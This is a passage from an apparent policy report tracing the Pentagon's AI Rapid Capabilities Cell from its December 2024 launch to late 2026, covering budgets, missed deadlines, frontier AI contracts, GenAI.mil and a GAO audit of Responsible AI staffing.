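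The 2026 request also contained an effort called "Frontier AI", which closely resembled the cell's mandate. According to HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, the department would work with generative AI companies and combatant commands on rapid prototypes, set criteria for taking on new pilots, and buy models centrally for use on networks at several classification levels. HigherGov gives no separate amount for this effort. The same project also had to pay for labelled and synthetic data and for shared cloud systems, including one that supported operations in Ukraine. The $582.6 million is therefore an upper limit for frontier AI within Alpha-1, and the true figure is probably far lower.

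The rise from 2026 to 2027 is harder to explain as money moved from other accounts, because the demonstration and validation line had almost no money left and the software platforms line was also due to grow. The department asked for more than twice what Alpha-1 had in 2026, and nearly 15 times the cell's original $100 million. A third of that request, $500 million, was for mandatory funding, which Congress would have to approve separately from the annual defence budget.

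## What was carried out, January 2025 to November 2026

The cell's first deadlines fell in mid-January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Nothing public shows that CDAO met them.

| Promise of December 2024 | Due | Outcome on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Small business awards | Mid-January 2025 | Unknown; CDAO's later statements on the cell name no winners |
| First two sandboxes | Mid-January 2025 | Unknown; no announcement of an opening |
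| Two more sandboxes | Summer 2025 | Unknown; no announcement of an opening |
| Four pilots | "Immediately" | Prototype work due to begin about June 2025; no public results |

CDAO may have met the dates without announcing it. Federal agencies record small business awards under the companies' names, so the contracts may exist without any visible link to the cell. A new administration also had little reason to publicize its predecessor's deadlines.

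The evidence on the sandboxes is a little more discouraging, because officials kept describing them as work in progress. In early 2025 Elliott, the cell's deputy director, told GovCIO Media & Research that the cell was pushing forward a sandbox, among other things. MeriTalk reported in June that CDAO and DIU were investing in sandboxes. In July 2026 CDAO's web page *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* still described the cell as "making investments" in infrastructure for experiments.

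Meanwhile, many staff got access to generative AI by another route. CDAO (2025) reported on 14 July that it was offering commercial models to the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary through the Army's Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace, which runs on software from Ask Sage. This met part of the demand for a chatbot but did not provide the four cloud environments for developers that Plumb had promised.

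### The first prototypes

The pilots started later than Plumb had said they would. Elliott, by then acting director, told AFCEA that the cell expected its teams to begin building prototypes that month. The interview is undated, but AFCEA placed it about half a year after the launch. MeriTalk reported that Elliott also spoke as acting director at the C4ISRNet conference on 4 June 2025, so the interview most likely took place that month.

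If that is right, two full 90-day increments passed before anyone began to build. The cell may have used the time to choose problems, find users and arrange a contract, all of which a pilot needs. But few people who heard "immediately" in December would have expected a six-month wait. The delay also left CDAO less than four months to commit its research money from fiscal 2024.

Elliott wanted finished prototypes within the year. He planned to test them throughout development, using each round of results to guide the next round of work, and to measure whether a tool had improved its users' performance "or maybe decreased" it. The department would have learned more from such tests than it had from Task Force Lima's logistics trial. He and other officials cited classification rules in declining to discuss the individual uses in depth, and the department has not published results since.

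He also expected the department to use the prototypes to answer larger questions, such as how much computing power it needed and how to pay for it. If a prototype solved a particular logistics problem, he said, the department would know that logistics was a good field for generative AI. But a model that drafts good resupply plans from tidy stock reports may do badly at another logistics task, such as predicting which aircraft parts will fail. A successful prototype would justify a second trial on a different problem, but not a decision about the whole field.

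### The test of medical chatbots

Some accounts mention the cell alongside a separate, better-documented project, in which testers found more than 800 potential problems in medical chatbots. Biometric Update's *Pentagon invests $1 billion in commercial AI for national security missions* mentioned the cell and the tests in the same sentence, so a reader could easily think the cell had run them.

The cell almost certainly did not run the red-teaming tests, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The tests belonged to CDAO's Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program, which worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025) quotes a department spokesperson describing the exercise as "complementary" to the cell's work. The department announced the results on 2 January 2025, only three weeks after the cell's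 launch. Plumb's plan to move CDAO's assurance work into the cell may have contributed to the confusion between the two.

More than 200 clinicians and health care analysts used fictional patients to test how well three well-known language models summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice. They found demographic biases among other faults. The department did not name the models, and the seriousness of the 800 findings is hard to judge without knowing how many conversations produced them. CDAO planned to turn the results into standard data sets for evaluating future suppliers, the kind of test the cell lacked at its launch.

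### The July 2025 contracts

CDAO made much larger commitments to frontier AI that summer. It awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June and announced contracts with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. An ordinary chatbot might draft a request for spare parts, whereas an agent could also check the stock records, fill in the form and send it.

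A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, and actual spending can be far lower. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) noted that the total would reach $800 million only if CDAO used all its options, "which isn't guaranteed". If CDAO ordered only $5 million of work from each company, it would spend $20 million, a fortieth of that total. Biometric Update's headline said the Pentagon was investing $1 billion, although the article itself put the contracts at nearly $800 million.

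It is uncertain whether the cell ran these contracts. CDAO awarded them under its own buying authority and did not mention the cell in its announcement. But the contracts' purpose closely fitted the cell's mandate, and Elliott had told AFCEA that the prototypes would be part of a contract, so the cell may well have supervised some of the work. The matching number of companies and pilots, four each, is weak evidence of a connection, because Plumb had sorted the pilots by purpose, not by supplier. The amounts are also inconclusive, because the contracts' combined ceilings were nearly 23 times what she had set aside for the pilots, but the pilot money could have paid for the first orders.

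Anthropic later refused to give up contractual limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

### CDAO under the research chief

The cell soon lost both its founders. Plumb left when the new administration began, and Doug Matty was head of CDAO by July 2025. Beck resigned from DIU that August.

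On 14 August the Deputy Secretary put CDAO under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, with immediate effect. CDAO (2025) said on 20 August that the department wanted to become an "AI-first enterprise" and that the move carried out the White House's AI Action Plan. Michael also consolidated several other innovation bodies that year, including DIU, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The cell's two parent offices, once peers, now both belonged to Michael's organisation. He could therefore have settled disagreements between the two chairs of the cell's board, though there is no public sign that the board was still meeting.

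Critics thought the department had downgraded its AI office. The Congressional Research Service quoted one who believed the armed forces would take the move to mean "This isn't a priority." In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025), Plumb and Michael Horowitz, another former defence official, argued that the department already had impressive pilots but had difficulty spreading them. In their view, CDAO's equal rank with the research office had helped it to turn stalled prototypes into working tools. They expected that, as part of the research office, it would have to send its projects through the ordinary budget and administrative process, and that commanders would conclude AI was still an experiment. They complained that even the new contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic kept the department in "experimentation mode".

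The article's main example was CJADC2, which Plumb had used in December 2024 as a yardstick for the cell's speed. She had then given nine to 12 months for its minimum viable capability. The article gave 18 months, plus another six before the system was in use around the world. The two figures may count from different starting points. On the 18-month timeline, the cell would not have had a minimum product until June 2026, so the example suggested slower delivery than it had at the launch.

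Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting principal deputy head, took the opposite view, telling Federal News Network that the move had made AI "more prominent" and freed the office to work faster. One reason he gave was that CDAO no longer had to maintain its own business office and could concentrate on delivering tools.

Both sides had a stake in the answer, since Plumb had run the office when it was independent and Mapes worked for the organisation that had absorbed it. Mapes's view on speed has some support, since CDAO released a chatbot service to the whole department within four months of the move. But the move may not have been the cause, because Elliott had already told AFCEA around June that he wanted to give general-purpose tools to any user in the department. The restructuring also weakened oversight in ways that Mapes did not mention.

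### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy built around seven "pace-setting projects":

- Swarm Forge, for teams of people and uncrewed machines;
- Agent Network, which puts AI agents into command-and-control systems;
- Ender's Foundry, for simulation and testing;
- Open Arsenal, which aims to turn intelligence into weapons and other capabilities faster;
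- Project Grant, on deterrence;
- Enterprise Agents, for office work;
- GenAI.mil, the chatbot service.

The cell was not on the list, even though most of the projects fell within the 15 areas it had inherited from Task Force Lima. Hegseth gave the lead to CDAO, now under Cameron Stanley, and told the office to define measures of how fast it was deploying AI and to report at least monthly, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

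CDAO has since reported more about these projects than it did about the cell's pilots. *Organization*, a CDAO web page with a short history of the office, credits Swarm Forge, working with Special Operations Command, with taking new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days. That is the length of one of the cell's increments. The entry gives no test results, so it is evidence of quick delivery but not of how well the drones worked. The history includes the 2025 move and the launch of GenAI.mil but not the cell.

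### From the cell to GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026. All three were cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. Most people had asked Task Force Lima for just a chatbot, and GenAI.mil gave them one. The Department of the Air Force also began phasing out NIPRGPT, one of the experimental systems that the task force had wanted to expand, in favour of GenAI.mil (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

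By April 2026 the service had more than 1.2 million users, about 40% of the people who could use it. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) similarly put adoption at under half in June. CDAO had earlier announced one million users and nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 prompts per user. Someone who relied on a chatbot for daily work could type that many in a week, so a large share of these users had probably only tried it.

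Elliott is the strongest link between GenAI.mil and the cell. He rose from deputy director of the cell to acting director and then director, and CDAO still called him director in December 2025, when GenAI.mil opened. DIU was supposed to supply the cell's leadership, but Elliott came from CDAO. By spring 2026 he was deputy head of CDAO for its "enterprise mission area". His official biography credited him with launching GenAI.mil and described him, in the past tense, as the cell's "founding" director.

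As director of the cell, he was responsible for leading the department's adoption of frontier AI and giving warfighters access to it through experiments. The later biography describes his new post in almost the same terms, so the cell's mandate seems to have moved with him.

There is less evidence that the cell's projects moved too. CDAO has not said that the cell built or paid for GenAI.mil, or that the cell's pilots shaped its design. GenAI.mil also offered one general product to everyone, while Plumb had described separate trials for each mission. The service shows continuity of leadership and purpose, but it is not evidence of how the four pilots performed, and their results are still missing.

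The GenAI.mil Task Force, which sends technical experts into military units to fit AI into their work, may be the closest successor to the pilots. Collins reported that its members had worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg to cut some tasks from days to minutes, a figure from Michael's office. Army Captain Ryan Hetrick and Air Force Captain Anthony McHugh lead the group. Collins did not mention the cell in her profile of the task force.

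### The audit of the safeguards

Plumb had argued in 2024 that better safeguards would let the department move faster. The best outside evidence on those safeguards comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress. The report examined "Responsible AI", the department's term for its approach to safe and trustworthy systems, and found that CDAO had problems with staffing and collaboration.

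*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that only three of the 10 authorised posts were filled in February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unofficial summary of the audit, adds that CDAO was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it restructured after the move to Michael's organisation. Critics of the move therefore had some reason to worry, although they had expected slower adoption and the harm here was to oversight.

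According to the same summary, the council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The cell was starting up for most of that time. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on the generative AI toolkit that the office released with the cell. Officials in four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete.

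These findings do not cover the testing inside the cell's pilots, which other staff may have done well. The armed services and agencies carry out much of the Responsible AI work themselves, and the three people at CDAO were supposed to guide the staff who checked the department's 378 reported uses of AI, not check them all themselves. Still, the Pentagon was giving AI to millions of users while most of CDAO's Responsible AI posts were empty. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

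### The cell's status in November 2026

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. The new name did not mark a technical advance, and the department promised to continue existing programmes without interruption. "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes," Stanley said in the announcement, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

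The department has not announced that the cell closed. In July 2026 the cell's web page still described the pilots in the present tense and carried a notice for companies to "stay tuned" for further challenges. The page used the department's new secondary name, so it had been edited since September 2025, but the edit added no results. GovCon Wire's *How DOW’s AI Rapid Capabilities Cell Is Accelerating GenAI for Military Missions* (2026) also called Elliott the cell's director in March 2026. The article is weak evidence that the cell was still active, because it promoted a conference and took most of its account of the cell's work from MeriTalk's June 2025 report.

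The renamed office's site does not show what became of the cell. In mid-2026 CDAO listed at least seven leaders, including the heads of its main programmes, but by late November the site listed only Stanley and Mapes. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespeople gave no updated account of the office's structure. The cell most likely stopped working as a separate unit between December 2025 and the spring of 2026, when Elliott changed posts, and his new office took over its job.
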